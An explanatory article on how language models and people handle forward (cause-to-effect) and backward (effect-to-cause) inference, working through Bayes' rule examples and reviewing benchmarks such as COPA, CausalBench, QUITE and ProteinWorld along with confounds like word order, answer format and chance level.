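# Forward and Backward Inference in Language Models and Its Bearing on Their Self-Prediction

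## What does it mean to reason forward or backward?

Forward inference is reasoning from a cause to its effect, from a premise to its conclusion, or from an input to the output it produces. Backward inference is reasoning from an effect, conclusion or output to its cause, premise or input. A doctor reasons forward when she expects an infection to cause a fever, and backward when she sees a fever and suspects an infection. For causes and effects, the two directions are also called predictive and diagnostic inference. *Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (Ding, 2010) explains these terms with a diagram. If the arrows run from causes to effects, prediction follows them and diagnosis goes against them.

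Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly get both kinds of question. A programmer may ask what a code change will break, or why the code broke. Questions about the model itself can also be forward ("What will you do here?") or backward ("What made you do that?"). Models often do better in one direction than the other, but a difference in scores can have several causes, some of which have nothing to do with the models.

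### How a language model learns and answers

Most language models are autoregressive: they produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they predict each token from the tokens before it. Underneath is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it, developers first run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the predictions are wrong. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, writes the quantity at stake as a sum over the text:

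log P(z) = Σ log p(zₖ₊₁ | z₀, …, zₖ)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Training increases the sum, which is the same as decreasing its negative, the loss. The formula contains no causes or premises. If a model learns that overloads crash websites, it does so because this helps it predict the next token in texts about websites.

After this stage, developers train the model further on narrower examples and reward good answers. Many recent models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the answer. This can matter a good deal for backward questions, because the model can replace one backward step with several forward ones by listing candidate causes, estimating how well each would predict the effect, and comparing them.

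*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) points out that a trained model can use the same weights to generate a text or to compute how probable a given text is. Researchers who study direction use both abilities. They let a model answer freely, or they give it several finished answers and check which one it assigns the highest probability.

It also matters where the model holds the relevant fact. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) distinguishes two places in which a trained model can hold new data. If the data are in the prompt, the model computes a temporary state from them and its weights don't change. Further training (fine-tuning) can instead write the data into the weights, and the model then has to answer without seeing them. For example, a server log pasted into a chat supplies in-context knowledge, while what the model can say about famous past outages without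 a document comes from its weights. The two kinds of knowledge can behave very differently when a question is reversed. The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer from B to A.

### Four directions

"Forward" and "backward" describe at least four different relations, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Reasoning forward can mean going from cause to effect, and reasoning backward from effect to cause. Suppose traffic to a website triples, the server can't keep up, and the site goes down. The forward question is what tripled traffic will do to the site, and the backward question is why the site went down. Intervention gives this relation its direction. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) uses a definition in which an arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside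 may change Y. Turning visitors away can prevent the crash, but switching the site off by hand does not undo the surge in traffic that came before.

**Premise and conclusion.** In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) test models on syllogisms with invented words, so that prior knowledge can't help. The forward step goes from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" to the conclusion "All troff are yomp." A backward question would start from that conclusion and ask what might make it true. "All troff are glon" would, together with the other premise, but so would many other things. The backward step is called abduction when the missing premise is a hypothesis that would explain an observation.

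An inference can run forward logically but backward causally. Suppose that only an overload crashes a certain website, and that the site has crashed. It follows from these premises that the site was overloaded. The reasoning is logically forward because it goes from premises to conclusion, but causally backward because it goes from an effect to its cause.

"Traffic tripled, so the site crashed" and "The site crashed because traffic tripled" report the same cause and effect in different orders. For a person, the order is mostly a matter of style, but a model trained to continue text from left to right may learn to treat the event mentioned first as the cause. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) found such a habit, which it calls the position heuristic, in models fine-tuned on texts that mostly mentioned one event before another. The models inferred the causal link only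 when the test question named the events in the same order as the training texts.

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) separated text order from causal direction more directly. The experimenters built chains of events with known causes and had a model turn them into stories, some with causes before effects and some with the order reversed. Models answered causal questions very well when causes came first, but they relied on the order of events even when it was misleading. When a model first extracted a graph of causes from the story and then answered from the graph alone, it did as well on reversed stories as on ordinary ones. So the model could identify the causes in a reversed story, but the order of telling interfered with its answers. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) is the most recent test of the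 same point and covered six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Putting the effect before the cause significantly lowered the performance of some of them, especially where the text left the causal link implicit. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question.

A model can reason forward or backward about its own input and output. For example, a user says they love spicy food and asks where to eat, and the model recommends a Thai restaurant. Predicting the recommendation from the prompt is forward inference, and working out from the recommendation what in the prompt led to it is backward inference. The cause may be the remark about spice, or perhaps just the name of the city.

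The network always computes from input to output, even when the question asks for the cause of an effect. If someone asks it why a site crashed, the crash is in the input and the cause is in the output. A model that continues the sentence "The site went down because" is moving forward through the text and from input to output, but backward from an effect to a cause. A low score on such an item could reflect any of these three directions, and an experiment can tell them apart only by changing one while the others stay fixed.

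### Why working backward takes more information

A small example shows the extra work needed to reverse a causal question. A website is overloaded in 5% of hours. This is the base rate of the cause, meaning how common it is before anyone has seen any evidence. The site crashes with probability 0.9 in an hour with an overload, and with probability 0.1 in an hour without one, for other reasons.

How likely is a crash, given an overload? The answer is 0.9, and the problem states it outright. How likely is it that there was an overload, given a crash? No number in the problem answers that. Bayes' rule puts it together from three of them:

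P(overload | crash) = P(crash | overload) × P(overload) / P(crash)

The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The bottom counts every way a crash can happen, so it is 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. The result is 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32. Only about a third of crashes come with an overload, even though 90% of overloads crash the site.

Counting hours makes the reason plain. Out of 1,000 hours:

| | Crash | No crash | Total |
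|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No overload | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The forward question uses only the top row, so its answer is 45 of 50, or 0.9. The backward question uses the left column, so its answer is 45 of 140, or about 0.32. Most of that column comes from the quiet hours because there are so many of them. It is easy to answer 0.9 to both questions by ignoring the base rate, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

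The backward answer can also change while the forward one stays the same, with an overload still crashing the site with probability 0.9. If overloads occur in 1% of hours instead of 5%, the probability of an overload given a crash drops to about 0.08. If they occur in half of all hours, it rises to 0.9. If the base rate stays at 5% but the site crashes in only 1% of hours without an overload, it is about 0.83. And if the engineers learn that a faulty update went live in the hour of the crash, an overload becomes less likely, because the crash already has an explanation. This drop in one cause's probability when another cause is found is called explaining away.

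It would be too quick to conclude that backward inference is harder by nature. The forward answer came free because the problem happened to state it. Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, start from more basic quantities: the base rate of the cause (P), the probability that the cause by itself brings about the effect (W), and the probability that the effect occurs without the cause (A). If the cause and its rivals work independently, the two answers are:

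P(effect | cause) = W + A − WA

P(cause | effect) = 1 − (1 − P)A / (PW + A − PWA)

The forward question now takes some calculation too. In the website example, W is about 0.889, since 0.889 + 0.1 − 0.089 = 0.9. The backward formula gives 1 − 0.095/0.14, the same 0.32 as before. The difference is that only the backward formula includes the base rate.

Backward questions can also be the easier ones. Suppose the company keeps only crash reports, and 32% of them record an overload. The backward answer can then be read directly from the reports, while the forward answer requires extra facts, such as how often the site crashes and how often it survives an overload. With the whole table, neither direction has an advantage. Forward questions tend to be easier in practice because causal knowledge mostly comes in the form of rows. Servers behave much the same under load from one company to the next,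 while the frequency of overloads varies with the business.

### What people do with the two directions

People also reason differently in the two directions, sometimes even when the probabilities are equal. In a 1980 experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether it is more likely that the daughter of a blue-eyed mother has blue eyes or that the mother of a blue-eyed daughter does. Many more people chose the daughter than the mother. The two probabilities should be equal. To get the first, we divide the share of mother-daughter pairs in which both have blue eyes by the share of mothers who do. To get the second, we divide by the share of daughters instead, and there is no reason to think that blue eyes are more common in one generation than in the next. People likewise expected to predict a son's height from his father's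 more accurately than a father's from his son's. In both cases, they trusted an inference from cause to effect more than an equally warranted inference from effect to cause.

One explanation is that people tend to overlook alternative causes when they reason from cause to effect, but not when they reason from effect to cause. Someone predicting the girl's eye color from her mother's tends to forget that her father also contributes, but remembers him when inferring the mother's eye color from the girl's. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* found this pattern in medical professionals judging psychiatric cases and in undergraduates judging everyday ones.

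The evidence for this neglect seems solid, but it is less clear what the neglect explains, because it should usually make predictions too low, not too high. In the formula above, other causes can only add to the chance of an effect, so people who forget them drop the term A and underestimate that chance. This is what Fernbach and Darlow found. They wrote 20 pairs of causes and effects and gave each pair two properties, one that could easily come from another cause and one that could not. For instance, a newborn may get dark skin from the father, but can hardly get a drug addiction from anyone except the mother. Their 180 participants judged predictions and diagnoses on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated the base rates and causal strengths, so that the researchers could use the formulas to calculate the answers participants should have given based on their own beliefs.

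People's diagnoses were about right, averaging 81.7 where other causes were weak and 58.5 where they were strong, against 79 and 61 from the formula. Their predictions averaged 72, against 81 from the formula, and barely changed with the strength of other causes. Across all items, people did not give significantly higher numbers in one direction than in the other, which does not fit well with the blue-eyed daughter example. Neglect of alternatives can explain why predictions don't change when they should, but it can't fully explain why people sometimes trust predictions too much. Ambuehl and colleagues offer it as an explanation for only some cases.

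Forgetting, too, only partly explains why people leave out relevant causes. In *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, participants still left them out when they had a diagram of the causes in front of them. They learned about invented kinds of things, such as a type of star, and the experimenters told them how often each cause produced its effect (40% or 80% of the time) and how often the effect appeared without it (25% or 75%). With 40% and 75%, the correct prediction when the cause is present is 0.4 + 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.85, while a person who ignores the alternative causes says 0.4. Participants' judgments came close to the correct ones when the experimenters stated whether the other causes were present or absent, so the mistake was partly one of effort.

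People find neither direction uniformly easier, and how well they do depends on what the question spells out. This is a warning for anyone testing language models.

### What a fair comparison has to match

To show that a model is worse at backward inference, an experimenter needs forward and backward questions that differ only in direction, but four other differences in particular tend to remain.

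A fair comparison has to give the model enough information to answer in both directions. Without the base rate, the forward question in the website problem still has a definite answer, but the backward question doesn't, because 0.08, 0.32 and 0.9 are each correct for some site. A model that gets the backward question wrong has then only failed to guess what the experimenter had in mind. The information for both questions should also come from the same source. If the forward question is about a document in the prompt and the backward question is about something from training, the questions differ in source as well as direction.

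Forward and backward questions can also differ in how many answers they allow. "Will the site crash?" has two possible answers, while "Why did it crash?" has dozens, from an expired certificate to a cut cable, so a sensible reply can be marked wrong if the answer key lists only one. Experimenters often deal with this by offering fixed options, but the wrong options must then be equally hard to rule out in both directions. Lampinen and colleagues took theirs from other true statements in the same dataset, so that a model could not pick the right answer just by recognizing words that had appeared together.

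Chance level depends on the number of options, and raw scores don't account for it. Suppose a model gets 60% on forward questions with two options and 40% on backward questions with five. Blind guessing would give 50% and 20%, so the model achieved a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing on the forward questions and a quarter on the backward ones, even though its raw score was higher on the forward ones. Some questions can also be guessed from their phrasing, which puts the real chance level above the nominal one. Lampinen and colleagues checked for this by testing the model before it had seen any of the invented facts, and it scored near chance.

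Wording is the hardest to hold constant, since reversing a question nearly always changes the sentence. The experiments with reversed stories show how much the order of mention alone can matter. People are sensitive to wording too. In a standard puzzle about mammograms, most people neglect the base rate of cancer, but Ambuehl and colleagues note that they do so less when the text explains that harmless cysts cause the false alarms. A useful control, which Lampinen and colleagues also ran, is to rephrase a question without reversing it. If a model fails on the rephrased version, it never learned the fact properly, and its failure on the reversed version is little evidence about the effect of direction.

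Even with all of this in order, one question may be harder than the other. Imagine a perfect reasoner who must answer yes-or-no questions about the website. When told of an overload, it answers "crash" and is right 90% of the time. When told of a crash, its best answer is "no overload", which is right in 95 cases out of 140, or 68%. Because the reasoner is perfect, its errors and the 22-point gap come from the problem itself. When errors are measured as a loss, this limit is called the entropy floor, the lowest loss any predictor can reach. A language model's lower backward score may reflect only this difference in difficulty.

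One way around the difficulty is to ask for probabilities and score each answer by its distance from the correct value, as Fernbach and Darlow did with people. A model that answers 0.8 to the forward question and 0.42 to the backward one is off by 0.1 both times. Another way is to give people the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four language models on one set of causal judgments. If people make errors on the same questions as the models, the questions themselves are a likely cause. If only the models do, the cause must be in how they learned or how they compute.

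## Are models better at naming effects than causes?

Models are sometimes better at naming effects than causes, but not consistently. In a well-known test of everyday causal knowledge, two models from 2023 were better at picking effects. A larger benchmark from 2024 tested nine models on both. On average, they did equally well on both in text problems, slightly better on effects in code, and much better on causes in math. Some of these gaps probably come from the order in which a text mentions the events, or from the form of the answer, rather than from the direction of the inference.

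### Choosing between two causes or two effects

The well-known test is the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), from 2011. Each item has a premise, a question that asks for either its cause or its effect, and two alternatives. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024) gives an example of each kind. In the backward example, a girl received a trophy, and the model has to choose whether the cause was that she won a spelling bee or that she made a new friend. In the forward example, someone tipped a bottle, and the model has to choose whether the liquid froze or poured out as a result. The wrong alternative should be related to the premise but have no obvious causal link to it, so that a model can't succeed just by noticing which words often occur together. A newer dataset, e-CARE, has the same format but is much larger, with about 17,000 questions written by crowd workers.

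COPA's cause and effect questions each have two options, so random guessing scores 50% on both kinds. But COPA doesn't ask for both the cause and the effect of the same event. For example, no question asks what winning a spelling bee leads to. If the writers made the cause questions harder, models would do worse on them for that reason alone.

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, compared questions about causes and effects on GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They had each model write a step-by-step explanation supporting each alternative before choosing one. On COPA, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 2 were more accurate on effects than on causes. Their explanations of causes were also more complicated and contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Only two of the three models showed this pattern, which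 counts against a general weakness with causes.

The hedging is informative because it increased with difficulty in the rest of the experiment. Dalal and colleagues measured an explanation's complexity by counting the steps a logic program needed to get from premise to conclusion, and the nouns in the explanation that did not appear in the question. Explanations of wrong alternatives had about 6% more steps and 10% more new nouns than explanations of right ones, and they contained more hedging. So the models' explanations of causes looked a little like their explanations of wrong answers.

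Dalal and colleagues suggest that an event has many more possible causes than possible effects. This may well be true of open questions, but it is less convincing here because the models only had to compare two alternatives, and the number of other possible causes doesn't affect that comparison. Tipping a bottle can also have many effects, from a stained carpet to an argument. The suggestion is more convincing as an explanation of the hedging. A balloon can expand for several reasons, so it is reasonable to write that someone "may" have blown into it, even when that is the right answer.

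The prompt also had the models reason from cause to effect in both kinds of item. Asked why a balloon expanded, the model explained how each possible cause, first blowing into it and then pricking it, would make it expand. With forward steps in place of the backward one, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 2 still did worse on causes than on effects.

COPA is no longer very useful for comparing how well models name causes and effects. Roemmele and Gordon report that the systems entered in a 2012 competition got 60–65% of the questions right, and that the best system of 2019 got almost 85%. In their own test, the largest Llama 2 model got 97.6% right, or 12 errors on 500 questions. If half of the questions asked for causes and all 12 errors were on those, the gap would still be less than five points. The questions are also available online, so models may have been trained on them.

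A high score doesn't show that a model follows the direction of causation, either. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the meaningful names in causal questions with placeholders while keeping the causal structure. This lowered accuracy on e-CARE across nine leading models from 2024 to 2026. Across all the benchmarks, accuracy fell in 39 of 40 model-benchmark combinations. This suggests that models rely heavily on associations between words, though some drop is expected because nobody can use everyday knowledge about an event without knowing what the event is. These associations work in both directions. Tipping a bottle goes with pouring whether the question asks for the cause or the effect, so a model that relied on the association alone could do well on both.

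### The same scenario, asked both ways

*CausalBench* (Wang, 2024) deals with the mismatch between events by asking four questions about every scenario. One goes from cause to effect and one from effect to cause, and the other two repeat these after an intervention on part of the scenario. The roughly 10,000 text scenarios come from CLadder, an earlier benchmark of causal questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the math and code scenarios, about 2,000 of each, using handmade ones as examples. GPT-4 Turbo and a separate program both worked out the answers, and people decided the cases in which they disagreed.

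The table gives the percentage of correct answers without intervention for five of the nine models, followed by the average of all nine.

| Model | Text, forward | Text, backward | Math, forward | Math, backward | Code, forward | Code, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.4 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 88.3 | 80.6 | 67.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | 70.9 | 74.7 | 87.1 | 78.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.6 | 59.6 | 56.8 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 75.7 |
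| Mistral 7B | 58.7 | 66.5 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.8 | 64.0 | 45.3 | 54.2 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
| Average of nine | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.2 | 77.9 | 68.9 | 63.8 |

On text, five models were better at forward inference and four at backward inference, and the averages are equal. On math, all nine models were better at backward inference, by 18 points on average. On code, six of the nine were better at forward inference, but much of the average gap comes from Llama 2 7B, without which it is 1.5 points. With interventions, the average gap on text stays below one point and the backward advantage on math is still 15 points, but the forward advantage on code disappears.

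It may seem surprising that backward questions were no harder on text, given that they usually require a base rate. The likely reason is in how the questions are phrased. In one of Wang's examples, parents' intelligence affects their child's intelligence, and the question is whether an intelligent child is more likely to have had intelligent parents. This asks only whether one thing makes the other more likely, and the answer to that is always the same in both directions. If A raises the probability of B, then B raises the probability of A, because both statements are true exactly when

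P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

In the website example, an overload raises the probability of a crash from 0.1 to 0.9, and a crash raises the probability of an overload from about 0.006 to 0.32. The sizes are very different, but we can tell that both are increases without knowing a base rate. Wang justifies the answer about the child with a forward comparison of how likely intelligent and unintelligent parents are to have an intelligent child. Unlike problems that ask for the actual probability, questions like this don't test the part of backward inference that needs extra information.

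The backward advantage on math is harder to explain, and it may have little to do with causes. Llama 2 7B got only 17.5% of the forward math questions with intervention right. If those are yes-or-no questions, like the example about the child, that is far below chance. A model can score that low if it gives nearly the same answer every time and the other answer is usually correct. Mistral 7B, which is also small, got 98.9% on the backward math questions with intervention, which is suspiciously high. If "yes" is correct more often in one direction than in the other, a model that tends to say "yes" will show a gap even if it ignores the direction.

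Wang also measured how often each model answered all four questions about a scenario correctly. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 61.4% of the math scenarios. If its success on each question were independent of the others, we would expect 0.786 × 0.883 × 0.917 × 0.960, or 61.1%. So when it got the effect right, it was hardly more likely to get the cause right in the same scenario. We would expect a stronger connection if it had worked out the causal structure once and used it to answer both questions. The connection was stronger on text, where it got all four right in 36.9% of scenarios, compared with about 29% expected under independence.

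### Reversing the claim

*CausalSim* (2026) reverses claims rather than questions. It pairs statements of the form "A implies B" with their converses, "B implies A", keeping the wording almost identical, and mainly measures the difference in a model's performance between the two. It tested six instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to follow instructions. Their performance differed systematically between the two directions, and a high score on the original statements did not guarantee a high score on the converses.

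This is a test of logic more than of finding causes. Rain implies a wet street, but a wet street doesn't imply rain, because a street cleaner may have come by. A model can correctly reject the claim that a wet street implies rain without working out why the street is wet. A model that tends to agree with any plausible sentence would accept the claim in both directions, and so would seem better at the forward one. The result is good evidence that models confuse a claim with its converse, but weak evidence that they are worse at naming causes than effects.

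The form of the answer can greatly affect how well a model does on causal questions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested models on cases in which the causal direction contradicts common sense, and varied only how they had to answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 0.263 out of 1 when asked, yes or no, whether one event caused the other, and 0.988 when it had to choose between an arrow from the first event to the second and an arrow the other way. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model also did better with the arrows. The models could still tell the directions apart when neutral labels replaced the names of the events. So a model can fail a yes-or-no question about causation even though it can identify the right direction. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have less trouble with such questions.

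Other recent benchmarks don't divide their questions by direction. In *CausalFlip*, for example, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) pair similar questions that have opposite answers. One asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and its partner asks whether the monsoon season causes both (yes). They train a model on one question and test it on the other, so a model that relies on similar wording gets the answer wrong. This is a good way to catch word matching, but it can't show whether a model is worse at naming causes than effects. Most published scores that separate the two come from 2023 and 2024 models, and it is unclear whether today's leading models have a gap in either direction.

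### When a story starts with the effect

COPA always states the premise first, so the cause appears first in questions that ask for an effect, and the effect appears first in questions that ask for a cause. A model that assumes events mentioned earlier cause those mentioned later would find the effect questions easier, even if it were equally good at both kinds of inference.

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, by Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, uses reversed stories to show that this is a real problem. In one example, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The reversed story describes the fundraiser first, then the wine tasting that made it possible, then the exhibition that led to the tasting. The causes are explicit in both versions. Researchers who had not seen the original chains read 100 of the stories and recovered the correct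 causal order in 98% of cases.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. GPT-4o had more trouble with reversed stories when the chain of events was longer. Neither asking for a chain of thought nor giving it worked examples helped much. Extracting a graph of the causes helped, but not when the researchers gave GPT-4o the story again along with the graph, perhaps because it went back to relying on the order of telling. That order also mattered in stories based on CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other websites, including stories made from the original sentences.

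Familiarity also affects accuracy, and its effect is easily confused with that of direction. Yamin and colleagues also compared causal links that fit a model's general knowledge with links that conflict with it, such as a stressful job leading to happiness. The stories in this comparison all put causes first. In those made from real sentences, accuracy was 90.9% on links that fit and 52.1% on links that conflicted. A chain of thought raised accuracy on the conflicting links only to 57.6%, while using the extracted graph alone raised it to 93.2%. If the causes in a benchmark are more unusual than the effects, models will seem bad at naming causes.

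These experiments can't show how much of the gap on COPA comes from word order. Measuring that would require asking for both causes and effects, with the cause stated first and with the effect stated first. If effect questions were easier only when the cause came first, word order would explain the gap. If they were easier in both orders, word order would not explain all of it, and the direction of inference could account for the rest.

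### Chinese and English

If models learn to expect causes first because most texts put them first, the habit should be stronger in a language where texts do so more consistently. Chinese and English are a good pair for testing this because, according to *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Chinese writers strongly prefer to mention the cause first, while English writers commonly start with either the cause or the effect (as in "X happened because Y", where the effect comes first).

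They built 400 short causal chains in both languages, on subjects such as school, health care and public transportation. In one chain, a toaster heats, the bread toasts, and an aroma spreads. Each chain also has a reversed version, which in this case begins with the aroma and works back to the toaster. The question is always a forward one, such as "What is the final result if the toaster heats?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

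| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.0 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
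| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 61.8 |

The smallest Qwen model fits the prediction well. Its accuracy fell by 14 points in Chinese when the effect came first, but by only 2.5 in English. Mistral 7B shows a weaker version of the same pattern, with losses of 7 and 2 points. The other six models, including every larger Qwen model, did slightly better in Chinese when the effect came first. The accuracy evidence for a habit specific to Chinese therefore comes from two of the eight models.

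Wang and colleagues also measured attention in the smallest Qwen model, which is how strongly the network draws on each earlier word as it processes a text. In reversed Chinese chains, the model gave more attention to the effect at the start of the sentence. Reversing a chain also changed the overall pattern of attention more in Chinese than in English. The similarity between the two versions' patterns was about 0.46 in Chinese and 0.64 in English, where 1 means the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to treat whatever comes first in a Chinese sentence as the cause.

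A simpler explanation for some of the drop on reversed chains could be that models repeat the last event they read, which requires no belief about causes. The correct answer is always the final effect, which is the last event before the question in the cause-first version. A model that always repeated the last event would get every cause-first question right and every reversed one wrong. Llama 3.2 3B got 27% on ordinary English chains and 64% on reversed ones, which also suggests that the test measures something besides causal reasoning.

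GPT-4o's failures on reversed stories make it doubtful that the order of mention stops mattering as models grow, though the results from the larger Qwen models suggest otherwise. The chains in the Chinese and English test have only three events, however, and GPT-4o had the most trouble with long stories. The problem may disappear in larger models for short texts but remain for long ones.

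## Can models work back to causes when the probabilities are given?

Current models can work back to causes when the probabilities are given, at least when they reason in writing before they answer. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo got about 37% of such problems right and mostly failed when it had to work back from effects. By late 2026, the best reasoning models (those trained to write a long chain of thought before answering) calculated the exact probabilities of hidden causes in a test built on invented facts.

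These problems allow a cleaner comparison than COPA and other tests of everyday knowledge. The prompt contains every number needed, including the base rates, so missing facts can't explain a model's wrong answer to a backward question. Each question also has a single correct answer, which a program can calculate. One direction can still require more calculation than the other.

### Causal networks and explaining away

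A causal network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. If a variable has no causes in the network, its table contains only its base rate. Otherwise, the table gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

Suppose two things can crash a website, an overload and a faulty update. Each is present in 10% of hours, independently of the other. Either one always crashes the site, and nothing else does. The probability of any combination is a product of entries from the tables:

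P(overload, update, crash) = P(overload) × P(update) × P(crash | overload, update)

Out of 100 hours, we should expect:

| | Hours | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Overload and faulty update | 1 | Yes |
| Overload only | 9 | Yes |
| Faulty update only | 9 | Yes |
| Neither | 81 | No |

The site crashes in 19 hours, and 10 of those have an overload. A crash therefore raises the probability of an overload from 0.1 to 10/19, or about 0.53, and it does the same for a faulty update. If the engineers then discover a faulty update, the probability of an overload returns to 0.1, because only one of the 10 hours with a faulty update has an overload. The update is then said to explain the crash away. If the engineers instead rule out a faulty update, an overload is certain.

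Until we know about the crash, learning of a faulty update doesn't change the probability of an overload. Once we know about it, the two are connected, because the crash requires at least one of them. This makes explaining away a good test of causal reasoning. A model that merely associates crashes, overloads and updates with each other would expect a faulty update to make an overload more likely, but once the crash is known, the update makes an overload less likely.

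Larger networks need much more calculation. Thirteen yes-or-no variables, for example, have 8,192 possible combinations. Forward questions can be laborious too, because we have to average over any direct causes the question leaves out.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the logic solver

*QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) compares the two directions on 30 networks made from published ones on subjects such as medicine, car insurance and severe weather. A language model turned the probability tables into sentences, and the first author checked them. Half of the networks take 34 or more sentences to describe. The model being tested reads the whole description and one or more observations, then has to give the probability of something else.

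The test set has 230 questions about ten of the networks. It includes 92 forward questions, 62 backward ones and 26 that require explaining away. Some questions fit none of these types because they mix directions. In the smallest network, for example, 15.31% of patients have gallstones. Flatulence occurs in 39.25% of patients with gallstones and 43.07% of those without. A very high level of the enzyme amylase occurs in 1.87% and 1.01%. How likely is such a level in a patient with flatulence? We first work backward from the flatulence, which lowers the probability of gallstones slightly, to 14.14%. Then we work forward to the enzyme:

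0.1414 × 0.0187 + 0.8586 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.0113

The table gives the main results in percent. ProbLog is a programming language for probabilities and logic. In the ProbLog rows, the language model only translated the text into a program, and a solver calculated the answer.

| Approach | Correct | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering directly | 36.7 | 57.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought | 37.1 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
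| Llama 3 8B, chain of thought | 11.4 | 87.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to answer directly | 21.5 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, translating into ProbLog | 19.2 | 4.8 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to translate into ProbLog | 54.5 | 16.9 | 28.6 |

Schrader and colleagues report that forward questions were the easiest and that the models working without the solver failed on both backward types. The fine-tuned translator did not have this problem.

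The solver did the backward reasoning, so this result doesn't show that the small Mistral model had learned to do it. The result does show that the sentences contained the necessary information and that a small model could often extract it. When the researchers supplied the descriptions already translated, so that the model only had to translate the observations and the question, it got 87.3% right. Most of its errors when it translated everything therefore came from the long descriptions. The same base model got only 21.5% right when it had to state the probability itself, which suggests that calculating was a bigger obstacle than reading. GPT-4 Turbo's results with ProbLog also suggest this. Most of its programs didn't work, but those that did gave the right answer 80% of the time, though they may have been for easier questions.

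Schrader and colleagues suggest that models did better on forward questions because their training texts more often say what a cause leads to than what an effect results from. This may have helped, but the models can't have relied much on what they had learned about the subjects in training, since GPT-4 Turbo got only 3.1% of the questions right without the descriptions. A more likely reason is that the model could often copy a forward answer from the prompt, while a backward answer took several steps to work out.

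The scoring may have widened the gap, because it allowed a relative error of only 0.01%. Taken literally, this rule would reject 1.13% in the gallstone example, where the exact value is 1.1316%. Copied numbers don't have to be rounded, so the rule would mostly penalize backward answers. But rounding can't explain most of the failures. GPT-4 Turbo's answers had a root-mean-square error of 0.30, not much better than the 0.36 from answering 50% every time.

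The comparison between types also rests on few questions. A score of 37% on 26 questions has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and the true margin is larger because the questions share ten networks. The result is good evidence that models from 2024 had trouble with backward calculations, but it shows only roughly how much worse they did on these than on forward ones.

### What reasoning models can do now

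In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) give newer models a backward problem they could not have memorized. For each round of their ProteinWorld test, they generate a new set of fictional protein classes, attributes and experiments, connected by random probabilities. The model starts with a probability for each class, chooses experiments, and uses the results to update those probabilities. The class affects the attributes, and these affect the results, so every update is a backward inference. The researchers compare the model's probabilities with those from Bayes' rule.

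Without reasoning, models violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. In a harder version with no exact formula, models that could run code still came close to the correct probabilities.

ProteinWorld has no matching forward questions, but the backward answers are exact, so forward answers could not be more accurate. So on problems of this kind, the best models no longer have the difficulty with backward inference that GPT-4 Turbo had, provided they can reason before answering. Longer or messier descriptions could still cause trouble, as they did for the translator in QUITE.

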